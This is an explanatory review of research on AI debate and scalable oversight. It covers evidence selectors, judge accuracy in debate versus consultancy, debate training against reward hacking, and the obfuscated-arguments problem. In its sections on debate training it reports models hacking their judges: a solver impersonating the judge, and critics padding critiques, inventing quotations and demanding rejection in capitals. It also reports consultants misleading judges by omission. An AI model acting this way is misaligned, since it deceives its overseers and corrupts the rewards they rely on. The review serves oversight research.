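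A naive judge can sometimes reach the truth without full disclosure. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a jury that starts out biased and treats selected evidence as a random sample. The jury still reaches the right decision if both sides choose to produce evidence. Botelho (2001), in *Strategic behavior at trial*, describes their set-up as tossing a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. The plaintiff shows only heads, the defendant shows only tails, and each toss costs the same.

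A simplified version without the jury's bias shows why this can work. Let each toss cost $c$, so that $H$ heads cost the plaintiff about $cH/p$ and $T$ tails cost the defendant about $cT/(1-p)$. The jury awards the plaintiff a share $H/(H+T)$ of the amount in dispute, $k$. Each side keeps producing evidence until one more piece costs as much as it gains:

$$\frac{kT}{(H+T)^2}=\frac{c}{p},\qquad \frac{kH}{(H+T)^2}=\frac{c}{1-p}$$

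Dividing the second equation by the first gives $H/T=p/(1-p)$, so the jury's estimate $H/(H+T)$ is exactly $p$. The side that the truth favors finds evidence more easily, so it shows more of it.

Rival selectors lose this signal because searching takes almost no effort and both sides must show the same number of sentences. Limiting how much each selector may search could restore it. In the invented text of 100 sentences, letting each selector search only 12 random ones would raise accuracy from 57% to 86%. In a lease of 6,000 sentences, however, a random 12 would include the decisive clause on page 212 only once in 500 attempts.

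The result for naive juries also depends on how the jury's bias is modeled. Botelho reports that Farmer and Pecorino modeled the bias differently and found that evidence from both sides could make the bias worse. The same might happen with a judge model that reacts too strongly to certain wording, since competing selectors would both learn to quote passages that contain it.

Competition can even reduce what the parties disclose. Gentzkow and Kamenica give the example of two drug companies, each able to reveal how well its own drug works. Half the customers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well. If both companies reveal their results, each sells to 34% of customers, compared with 25% if both stay silent. But if only one reveals its results, it sells to 20% and its competitor sells to 40%. So both stay silent. If each could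 also reveal the results for the other's drug, full revelation would be an equilibrium. Selectors are closer to this second case, because each can quote any sentence in the text, including those that damage a rival's answer.

*Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) models how costs change what parties disclose. Each party may hold a private piece of evidence, which it can conceal but not falsify. If disclosing and concealing are both free, each party discloses what it would have disclosed alone. If disclosing is costly, a party with fairly good evidence is more willing to stay silent when others are likely to speak, because it expects their evidence to move the decision maker closer to the truth anyway. Adding a party with opposing interests can then leave the decision maker worse off. If concealing is costly instead, each party discloses more when the others do.

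Selectors that read the same text differ from these parties, but designers can choose whether to penalize them for disclosing evidence or for concealing it. A penalty for every sentence shown, like the length penalties in systems that select text for search, penalizes disclosure. To penalize concealment, designers could check the unselected sentences and lower a selector's reward when those sentences contain strong evidence.

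## Does debate, with arguments as well as quotations, keep persuasion tied to truth?

Debate lets each side explain why a quotation matters and object that its rival has quoted out of context, neither of which a selector can do if it can only quote. In the usual experiment, two sides read a text the judge can't see, quote from it, explain their quotations and answer each other.

Arguments also let a debater say that something is missing from the text. For example, an honest debater can say that no clause in a lease gives tenants a general right to leave early, and a rival who knows of such a clause can refute the claim by quoting it. If the rival quotes only a clause about tenants who fall ill, the judge has some reason to think the lease contains no general right.

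A debater who writes freely can also lie. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, limited this with a quote-checking tool. The tool searches the text for each passage the debater marks as a quotation, and labels it "verified" if it matches exactly and "unverified" if it doesn't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without the tool, a debater with a wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right.

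The tool checks only that a quotation is genuine, not what a debater says about it. It would verify the hay sentence, and it would verify three clauses from the lease even if no one mentioned page 212. To expose an omission, the opponent has to find the missing passage and have room to quote it, and the judge has to see why it matters.

### Debates between people

Studies in 2022 had found that debates of only one or two turns didn't help readers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first clear success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They recruited 19 people at New York University, including 12 undergraduates from its debate team, to argue about science fiction stories from QuALITY. They used questions that most hurried readers got wrong but all unhurried readers got right, and dropped questions that a sentence or two could settle. The judge chose between the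 right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The judge's score was

$$\log_2 p-0.05\,t$$

where $p$ is the final probability of the right answer and $t$ is the number of times the judge prolonged the session. Judges maximise their expected score by reporting their true beliefs and stopping when another round isn't worth its cost. In consultancy, one person defended an answer that was right half the time, with twice as much space per turn. The table shows how often the judges, who were always people, chose the right answer.

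| Who argued | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

With human debaters, debate also took fewer rounds than consultancy (2.7 on average against 4.0) and revealed less of the story (3.5% against 5.8%). Judges working with human consultants scored −1.24 on average, which is worse than the −1 they would have scored by saying 50% at the start and stopping.

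Michael and colleagues then examined every wrong judgement, about 25 for each format. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, despite being free to ask for it. These consultants misled by omission, which checking quotes can't detect. In debate, the most common problem was that the honest debater didn't use important evidence well (46% of errors). Judges also missed a clear argument in 38% of the debate errors and stopped after a single round in 25%.

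Judges were no more accurate with GPT-4 debaters than with GPT-4 consultants, but GPT-4 was a poor debater and a poor liar. About a third of the text it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. Judges of GPT-4 consultants were right more often when the consultant defended the wrong answer (87%) than when it defended the right one (74%). Judges should be less accurate with a consultant that is better at deceiving them, as they were with human consultants.

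### Making the debaters more persuasive

Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. To make a debater more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model that hadn't read the story picked the one most likely to convince a judge. A selector works similarly, but it chooses among sentences instead of arguments. Debates and consultancies both had three rounds and at most 900 words in total.

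| What the judge has | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| One consultant | 54% | 78% |
| Two debaters | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | probably at least 89% |

They then varied how persuasive the models were. They measured this without an answer key by holding a tournament and giving each debater an Elo rating, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share of

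$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(E_2-E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. Each debater also got separate ratings for arguing right answers and wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive with right answers, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The judge therefore became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

In consultancy, by contrast, picking more persuasive arguments helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers and bad at defending wrong ones, which left them more room to improve at defending wrong ones. The debaters had the same training, so accuracy probably rose in debate because each debater faced an opponent. A more skilful honest debater can expose more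 of what a dishonest one leaves out.

This is the best evidence that competition can keep persuasion tied to truth, although Khan and colleagues call it weak evidence about optimal play. Picking the best of 16 arguments puts far less pressure on a model than training it to win, and the models had already received training that encouraged honesty.

Letting human judges ask questions made no difference to their accuracy in debates, but their confidence helped indicate when they were right. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. When judges of debates were wrong, it was usually because the debater defending the right answer made a weak case, often by choosing poor quotations. Poor evidence selection therefore still limited judges' accuracy, even with arguments added.

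*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained a model on debates against itself, again about QuALITY stories. Judges became more accurate when the debaters had been trained to win, but not when consultants had been trained to persuade. The experiment also included "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side has seen the other's. Comparing this with debate shows how much the replies contribute. Double consultancy is the closest equivalent to the 2019 test of rival selectors, which also couldn't respond to each other.

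### When the judge can see the whole problem

In all these experiments, the debaters had read a story and the judge hadn't. Part of the benefit may therefore have come simply from showing the judge the relevant passages. With a maths problem or a computer program, the judge can see everything but may be unable to tell whether an answer is right.

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judge models when the task involved a text the judge couldn't see. When the judge could see the whole problem, in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, debate wasn't consistently better than having the judge answer alone.

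Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied what makes debate succeed or fail on visible problems. A stronger model proposes an answer and defends it, and a critic says whether it agrees and why. The judge then labels the answer right or wrong, and a developer could use that label as a training reward. In their version of consultancy, there is no critic, but the proposer still defends its own answer. This is a fairer comparison with debate than making the proposer defend a randomly assigned answer.

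The table gives the gain from debate in macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that counts performance on right and wrong answers equally. The last two columns show the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked through the problem itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
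| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (within chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (within chance) | 67% | 53% |

Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. This kind of improvement is more useful for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards the model for giving it. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. These judges also tended to stop checking once a critic was present, and summarised its opinion instead.

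Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps when the critic knows better than the judge and the judge checks what the critic says. This fits the results, but with only five pairs it could be a coincidence. The size of the gain also depends on the prompt. A simpler prompt cut the gain for the larger Qwen pair to 7.3 points.

Further replies added almost nothing. In the three successful pairs, judges who read only the proposed answer and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. So on these problems the benefit came from one independent critique. A judge who can see the problem can check a criticism directly, but one who can't see the story may need the other side to quote the passage that answers it.

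### People and models with opinions of their own

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who might already believe the wrong answer, unlike judges of invented stories, who start without an opinion. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between the two statements in a pair, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

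| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were clearly more than chance. Consultancy didn't help people, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the people who read debates had started lower, at 41.3%, and the two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, which could be chance with fewer than a hundred people in each group. The improvement within the debate group is better evidence than the comparison with consultancy.

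The paper's title is also a little too strong about AI judges. Most of them already knew the facts, so they had little to learn from debate and could be misled by it. When Carro and colleagues used prompts to give half of the judges a false general belief and half a true one, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. It made little difference to the other three large models. These prompts told the judge to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the debate gave strong reasons, so the results partly depend on how each model balanced the two instructions.

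*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports results more favourable to AI judges. All five kinds of judge tested on factual claims, including humans and models without an assigned persona, were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. The most accurate, at 78.5%, were models given the personas of particular people, in debates where the debaters knew the judge's persona.

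The large gains of 2023 and 2024 therefore depend on the judge lacking information the debaters can supply. Model judges usually lack access to a text, while ordinary people may lack knowledge of the subject. The benefit is narrower when the judge can see the whole problem. A critic then helps if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge takes the trouble to check.

### Training a model by debate

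These studies usually used debate to get a verdict on a particular question. Irving and colleagues proposed it mainly as a way to train models, with the verdict serving as a reward. The developer's goal is then a model that gives good answers without a debate. A protocol can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran the most substantial test of debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge model's verdicts provide the reward. Reward hacking here means that the trained model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward stops reflecting whether its answers are right.

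The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those in a well-known American mathematics competition. The same model acts as the solver, which writes a solution, and as the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't change during training. It votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share $r$ of votes in its favour, and the critic's is $1-r$, apart from penalties for length and format. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

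In a post of the same name, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that only the solver's first answer matters after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. The critic may even lie, as long as the solver's answers improve.

When the judge read solutions without a critic, its approval kept rising, while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The solver had learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

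With a critic, the solver didn't develop these tricks. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, and the judge's verdicts continued to track the truth for much longer. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the answer key. The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

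Debate training was also slower, because its learning rate was four times lower and half of each batch went to the critic. This may explain some of the delay in hacking. But slower learning alone doesn't obviously explain why the impersonation was still missing late in training.

### Stopping the critic from hacking the judge

The critic also hacked the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues warn that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

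They limited each critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, which kept the contest balanced, but a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Even with the limit, the critic's output included quibbles about the wording of problems and demands, in bold type and capitals, that the judge reject the solution. One version of its prompt included an instruction to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely later, because confirming a solution earned no reward.

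With a weaker judge, which couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Khan and colleagues' quote-checking tool would have caught these, but the maths debates didn't include one. Giving the solver a turn to reply helped the weaker judge considerably and raised the solver's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. With the normal judge, the extra turn made no difference in preliminary tests.

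Other results from the same project help explain why convincing and correct come apart:

- Kenton and colleagues trained a critic to bring the judge to the right verdict, whichever that was. It improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when it was rewarded directly for doing so, so it could recognise a right answer more easily than it could convince the judge of one.
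- Rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from the answer key did. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge works on nearly any problem, while mathematical skill is more specific.
- Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led to faster hacking than showing it one. A side-by-side comparison is therefore no substitute for an opponent who looks for errors.

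Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with those of a parallel experiment from 2026, in which a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to debate easier mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solver's accuracy also rose in that experiment, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. The training partly worked, but the later debates would have been a poor way to check whether a given solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think the results may differ because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which led the researchers to limit its reasoning to 768 tokens.

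Both experiments used mathematics, where an objection is either sound or not. Developers would most want debate training for work that has no reference answers to check against, such as open-ended research or summaries of long documents. A critic's rhetoric may be harder to resist in that kind of work, but neither experiment tested this.

### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

A more basic objection to debate is that an honest debater may know an argument is wrong without being able to say where the error is. Barnes described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after experiments with human debaters.

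Suppose a dishonest debater uses a chain of 100 definitions and cross-references to argue that the lease lets the tenant leave early. Every quotation is genuine, but one link is wrong, and neither debater knows which. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is false, so can infer that some link is wrong. But if there is time to examine only one link, the honest debater has a 1% chance of picking the faulty one. The judge will probably see a challenge to a sound link and side with the dishonest debater.

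The judge can't solve this by rejecting all long arguments, because some true conclusions need them. A judge who examines the links one at a time may also miss how weak the whole argument is. If there are 100 independent links and each is 99% likely to hold, the chance that all of them hold is only 37%.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a remedy in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim but doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks one of these claims and marks its probability as too high or too low. The debate repeats these steps on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge directly.

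In the lease example, the estimator can give every link a probability of 99%, which implies the conclusion is probably false. To defeat these estimates, the prover has to show that one of them is wrong. A prover who can't tell the good links from the bad one can't reliably do this.

The protocol has a corresponding weakness with true claims. If all 100 links hold, the estimator can still give each one 99%. These estimates are nearly right, but together they wrongly imply that the conclusion is more likely false than true. The proof therefore assumes that true claims have stable arguments, meaning ones whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. An argument is stable if, for example, three separate clauses each give the tenant the right to leave. If the estimator gives each clause 90%, the conclusion is 99.9% likely, and lowering each to 85% only reduces this to 99.7%.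 Under the stability assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. It is unknown whether most important questions have stable arguments, and a long lease could easily depend on a single chain of definitions.

The experiments described above hardly test this objection. An honest debater can usually find the decisive passage in a short story, and Elasky and colleagues say that the theoretical problem doesn't directly apply to their short exchanges. The problem should matter more as arguments get longer and the models making them get more capable.

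Proofs about debate usually also assume that the judge makes no mistakes on the claims that finally reach it. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied how debaters learn from a judge who sometimes errs. They found problems on which the best learner makes only $d$ mistakes in total if the judge is always right, but at least a constant multiple of $d\times k$ mistakes if the judge gets $k$ debates wrong. If $d$ is 10, for example, the number of wrong answers can grow about ten times as fast as the number of misjudged debates. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label adds only about one mistake in the long run.

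They also found problems that two debaters can learn after a few mistakes if they cooperate, but can't learn at all if they oppose each other. The honest side may have a winning strategy that training never finds.

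## Do human overseers judge better with evidence alone or with arguments added?

An argument can explain why a passage matters, but it takes time to read and can lead a person to abandon a correct judgement. Overseers who see only passages have to draw their own conclusions. Experiments since 2022 suggest that adding arguments or explanations to passages rarely helps people judge better overall, and that it makes their judgements worse when the explanation is wrong.

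### Ninety seconds with a story

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for assigned answers, half of them wrong. For each answer, a writer wrote an argument of up to 500 characters and picked one to three snippets from the story. Whenever a reader chose their answer, writers earned a bonus of $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong, since wrong answers are harder to defend. They therefore had much the same incentive as a model trained to select the evidence that convinces a judge.

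Then 194 crowdworkers chose between the right answer and one wrong answer, with 90 seconds to consult a story of about 5,000 words. They saw the story alone, the story with snippets for both answers, or the story with snippets and arguments for both. The table shows the percentage of correct choices, grouped by how the researchers had picked the wrong answer.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story alone | With snippets | With snippets and arguments |
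|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried readers often chose it | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Unhurried readers called it the best distractor | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |
| Both | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

Evidence snippets raised accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Adding arguments didn't help. Accuracy was 2 to 5 points lower with them, although Parrish and colleagues don't treat that as a clear effect. Readers were also faster with snippets, taking a median of 54 seconds compared with 69 without them.

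Clicking on a snippet scrolled the story to that passage and highlighted it, so readers could see the lines around it. Everyone who saw snippets had this feature, so its separate effect is unknown.

Each extra snippet for an answer raised the share of readers who chose that answer by 2.8 points, or by 4.2 points when they also saw arguments. Ten more words of argument added about 1.2 points. Answers with more snippets may have had better support in the story, which would explain part of the increase. But an advocate probably also gains an advantage by quoting more. Giving both sides the same number of snippets would remove that advantage.

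The two arguments didn't answer each other, so the team added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). Sixteen of their best readers had up to five minutes per judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time with the story and snippets, 72.8% with arguments as well, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. When the payments encouraged readers to decline to answer unless they were at least 75% sure, they gave 4.9 right answers for every wrong one, both with and without arguments. None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was clearly more than chance.

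All these readers could look things up in the story, unlike the judges in the more successful debates of 2023.

### When the explanation is wrong

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations from GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Eighty crowdworkers each judged whether 20 claims were true. Other people had based the claims on Wikipedia and worded them to fool readers. One group of crowdworkers saw only the claims. The other four groups also saw either ten Wikipedia paragraphs found by a search model, GPT-3.5's verdict and explanation based on those paragraphs, both the paragraphs and GPT-3.5's response, or a pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

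GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements, split by whether that verdict was right.

| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| Ten paragraphs | 79 | 54 |
| Verdict and explanation | 87 | 35 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Paragraphs, verdict and explanation | 87 | 43 |

Averaged over all claims, people judged about as accurately with paragraphs as with explanations (73% and 74%), but took one minute per claim with explanations instead of two and a half. When the explanation was wrong, though, its readers did worse than people with no help. They often said it had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong.

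Showing explanations for both sides removed this over-reliance, but accuracy fell by 14 points on the claims where the single explanation was right. GPT-3.5 could make a good case for a false claim by changing a fact. For example, one claim ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, and the supporting explanation repeated this, although he ranks fifth. A selector that can only quote from an accurate source can't change facts this way.

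Passages had a drawback too. People who saw the paragraphs were more confident than people who saw only explanations, including when they were wrong.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations against links to sources. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, with answers from a fictional AI, Theta, that was right half the time. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so these explanations were in effect arguments for an assigned side.

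| Theta's reply | Accuracy when Theta was right | Accuracy when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Links were the only addition that helped noticeably in both cases, even though people clicked on one only 22 to 28% of the time. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links. This did little harm here because the linked pages were relevant and mostly accurate, but links to misleading pages might well make an answer seem just as credible.

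A few of the wrong explanations contradicted their own answers. In one, the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil was followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People relied less on explanations like this. A model trained to persuade would probably learn to avoid such contradictions.

### Sentences an AI wasn't sure about

Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most detailed comparison of what to show an overseer. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences was accurate. The sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024, and trained fact-checkers supplied the reference verdicts.

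The researchers also trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to fact-check, using demonstrations by human fact-checkers. The system splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for evidence that supports or contradicts each one, and copies relevant quotations. It then explains its reasoning and gives a verdict. It does this 50 times per sentence, discards badly formatted attempts, and takes the most common verdict. Its confidence is the share of the remaining attempts that agree with that verdict.

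The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers without its help. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right on only 60.5%, while the majority vote of several people was right on 71.3%. Using the AI's verdict when it was confident and the human majority otherwise gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The study then tested whether the AI could still help people judge the sentences that were hard for it. Ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each, judged these sentences with different parts of the AI's output or with none. Everyone could also search the web. The table shows individual accuracy on the 280 sentences for five of the groups.

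| What people saw | All 280 | AI verdict right | AI verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two full outputs with opposite verdicts | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

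The paper's chart gives the unassisted accuracy as 69.3%, but its appendix gives 67.3%, which fits the breakdown better. The paper doesn't report the 45%, which follows from the other two numbers in its row.

Search results with quotations were the only help that clearly improved people's overall accuracy. They helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts made people follow the AI more whether it was right or wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A bonus for accuracy didn't stop this over-reliance.

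The opposing outputs in the last row, a form of one-turn debate, caused no over-reliance but didn't help either. Jain and colleagues point out that their AI had no training in arguing both sides and that this display had twice as much text as any other, so people may have ignored it.

The overall benefit of quotations is less certain than the harm from verdicts. If quotations had no effect, a difference as large as the one between 67.3% and 73.3% would occur by chance 2.3% of the time, according to the paper. With nine kinds of help to compare, at least one such result would occur by chance about one time in five. The over-reliance on reasoning and verdicts was far too large to be explained by chance in this way.

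### How accurate the AI has to be

These three studies suggest a rough rule for when explanations are worth showing. Suppose that an explanation makes people $g$ points more accurate than evidence does when the AI is right, and $\ell$ points less accurate when it is wrong. Evidence is then the better choice whenever the AI's own accuracy is below

$$\frac{\ell}{g+\ell}$$

| Study | Gain from explanations when the AI is right | Loss when it is wrong | AI accuracy needed |
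|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Kim and colleagues | 5 | 15 | 75% |
| Jain and colleagues | 7 | 19 | 74% |

The three thresholds are surprisingly close, given that the studies used different tasks and defined evidence differently. They are estimates, because a better AI makes its remaining mistakes on different and probably harder questions. Still, they help explain why quotations worked best on the 280 difficult sentences, where the AI's accuracy of 60.5% was well below the threshold. Jain and colleagues found that some fuller displays did better than quotations on sentences where the AI was more confident.

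The rule counts all mistakes equally. But an overseer whose verdicts will train the AI should worry more about approving wrong answers than about rejecting right ones, and so has reason to prefer evidence alone even above the threshold.

### Practice makes the help less useful

After comparing the displays, Jain and colleagues collected more judgements from people who saw search results and quotations. Using the majority vote of these people on the sentences where the AI was unsure raised overall accuracy to 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% for the AI combined with unassisted people.

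However, this round was open to people who had already taken part, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. A third wave makes this quite likely, because by then unassisted individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Combining their majority vote with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%, about the same as showing them quotations (90.5%). The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the 280 hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

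The benefit of combining people with AI therefore held up better than the benefit of quotations. People who know how to search for evidence may gain little from an assistant that searches for them, at least when they have enough time and can search the whole web. This doesn't show whether the same is true when a source is too long for them to search properly.

### A fact-checker is not an advocate

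The good results for quotations came from an AI that had learned to check facts. It looked for evidence on both sides and quoted it before giving a verdict. A selector starts from its assigned answer, so it does neither.

One step in the DeepMind system did depend on approval. A reward model based on the preferences of the people who had written the demonstrations chose which attempt to display from those that reached the most common verdict. Those people knew how to check facts, and the system had only a few dozen attempts to choose from, so this step favored persuasiveness much less strongly than training a model to persuade would.

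A persuader's evidence can mislead people even without arguments. The 2019 selectors offered no arguments, yet on RACE a single sentence chosen for a wrong answer nearly doubled the share of people who picked it. Persuaders also chose the snippets in the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, and those snippets did help, but readers had snippets for both answers and could open the story. None of these experiments tested a single selector trained to persuade, with readers who could look at the source but had no time to read it all.

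Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, also warn about cherry-picking. In their experiment, 208 people each saw eight claims with an AI's verdict, its level of certainty and two documents it had used. Two-thirds also saw an explanation, either of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. All participants then chose whether to rely on the verdict or do more research.

People reported using the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other information. They relied on the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no clear difference. Warren and colleagues suggest that having the documents kept the explanations from causing over-reliance. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because everyone had the documents.

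Participants often noticed when an explanation didn't match the documents. Warren and colleagues expect mismatches to be harder to notice in longer or more complex documents, where evidence quoted out of context could be highly persuasive. They also withheld the names of the sources, and some participants judged reliability by whether a document contained statistics. A selector trained on these readers' reactions could learn to favour sentences with numbers.

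Asking overseers whether the evidence was useful wouldn't reliably reveal these problems. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. They also reported more trust in AI afterwards.

### What a person can check without reading everything

An overseer can check a claim without relying on the passages an AI offers. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, ask when a person with limited time can safely accept a claim by checking parts of it. In their main example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organiser lists every requirement the schedule must meet, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once. The organiser then picks requirements at random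 and checks them against the original records.

If the list has $J$ requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a random check has at least a $1/J$ chance of landing on a broken one, whatever the AI writes. People also make mistakes. If the organiser carries out each check correctly with probability $c$, a false claim passes a single check with probability at most

$$\bar q=1-\frac{c}{J}$$

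The organiser rejects the claim after any failed check and accepts it after $n$ passes, where $n$ is large enough that $\bar q^{\,n}$ is below the acceptable risk of being fooled. With 100 requirements, a 5% risk and checks that are 90% reliable, $n$ is 332.

Requiring this many checks also puts true claims at risk, because one mistake by the organiser can lead to a rejection. Even with 99.9% reliable checking, the organiser needs 299 passes, and a conflict-free schedule is guaranteed only a 74% chance of being accepted, assuming the AI always supplies the right records.

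Random checks work better when problems are common. If a tenth of the lease's 300 pages contradicted the AI's answer, the tenant could read fewer than 30 random pages and have a 95% chance of finding one that did. If only page 212 contradicted it, the tenant would need to read 285 pages for the same chance.

Follow-up questions can be more efficient, since a person can ask about whatever looks suspicious. But a dishonest AI can use its answers to steer the person away from the weak point, so the chance of exposing a false claim may be unknown. Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing a fixed share of the checks at random and using the rest for follow-up questions. The guaranteed chance of exposing a false claim then depends only on the random share.

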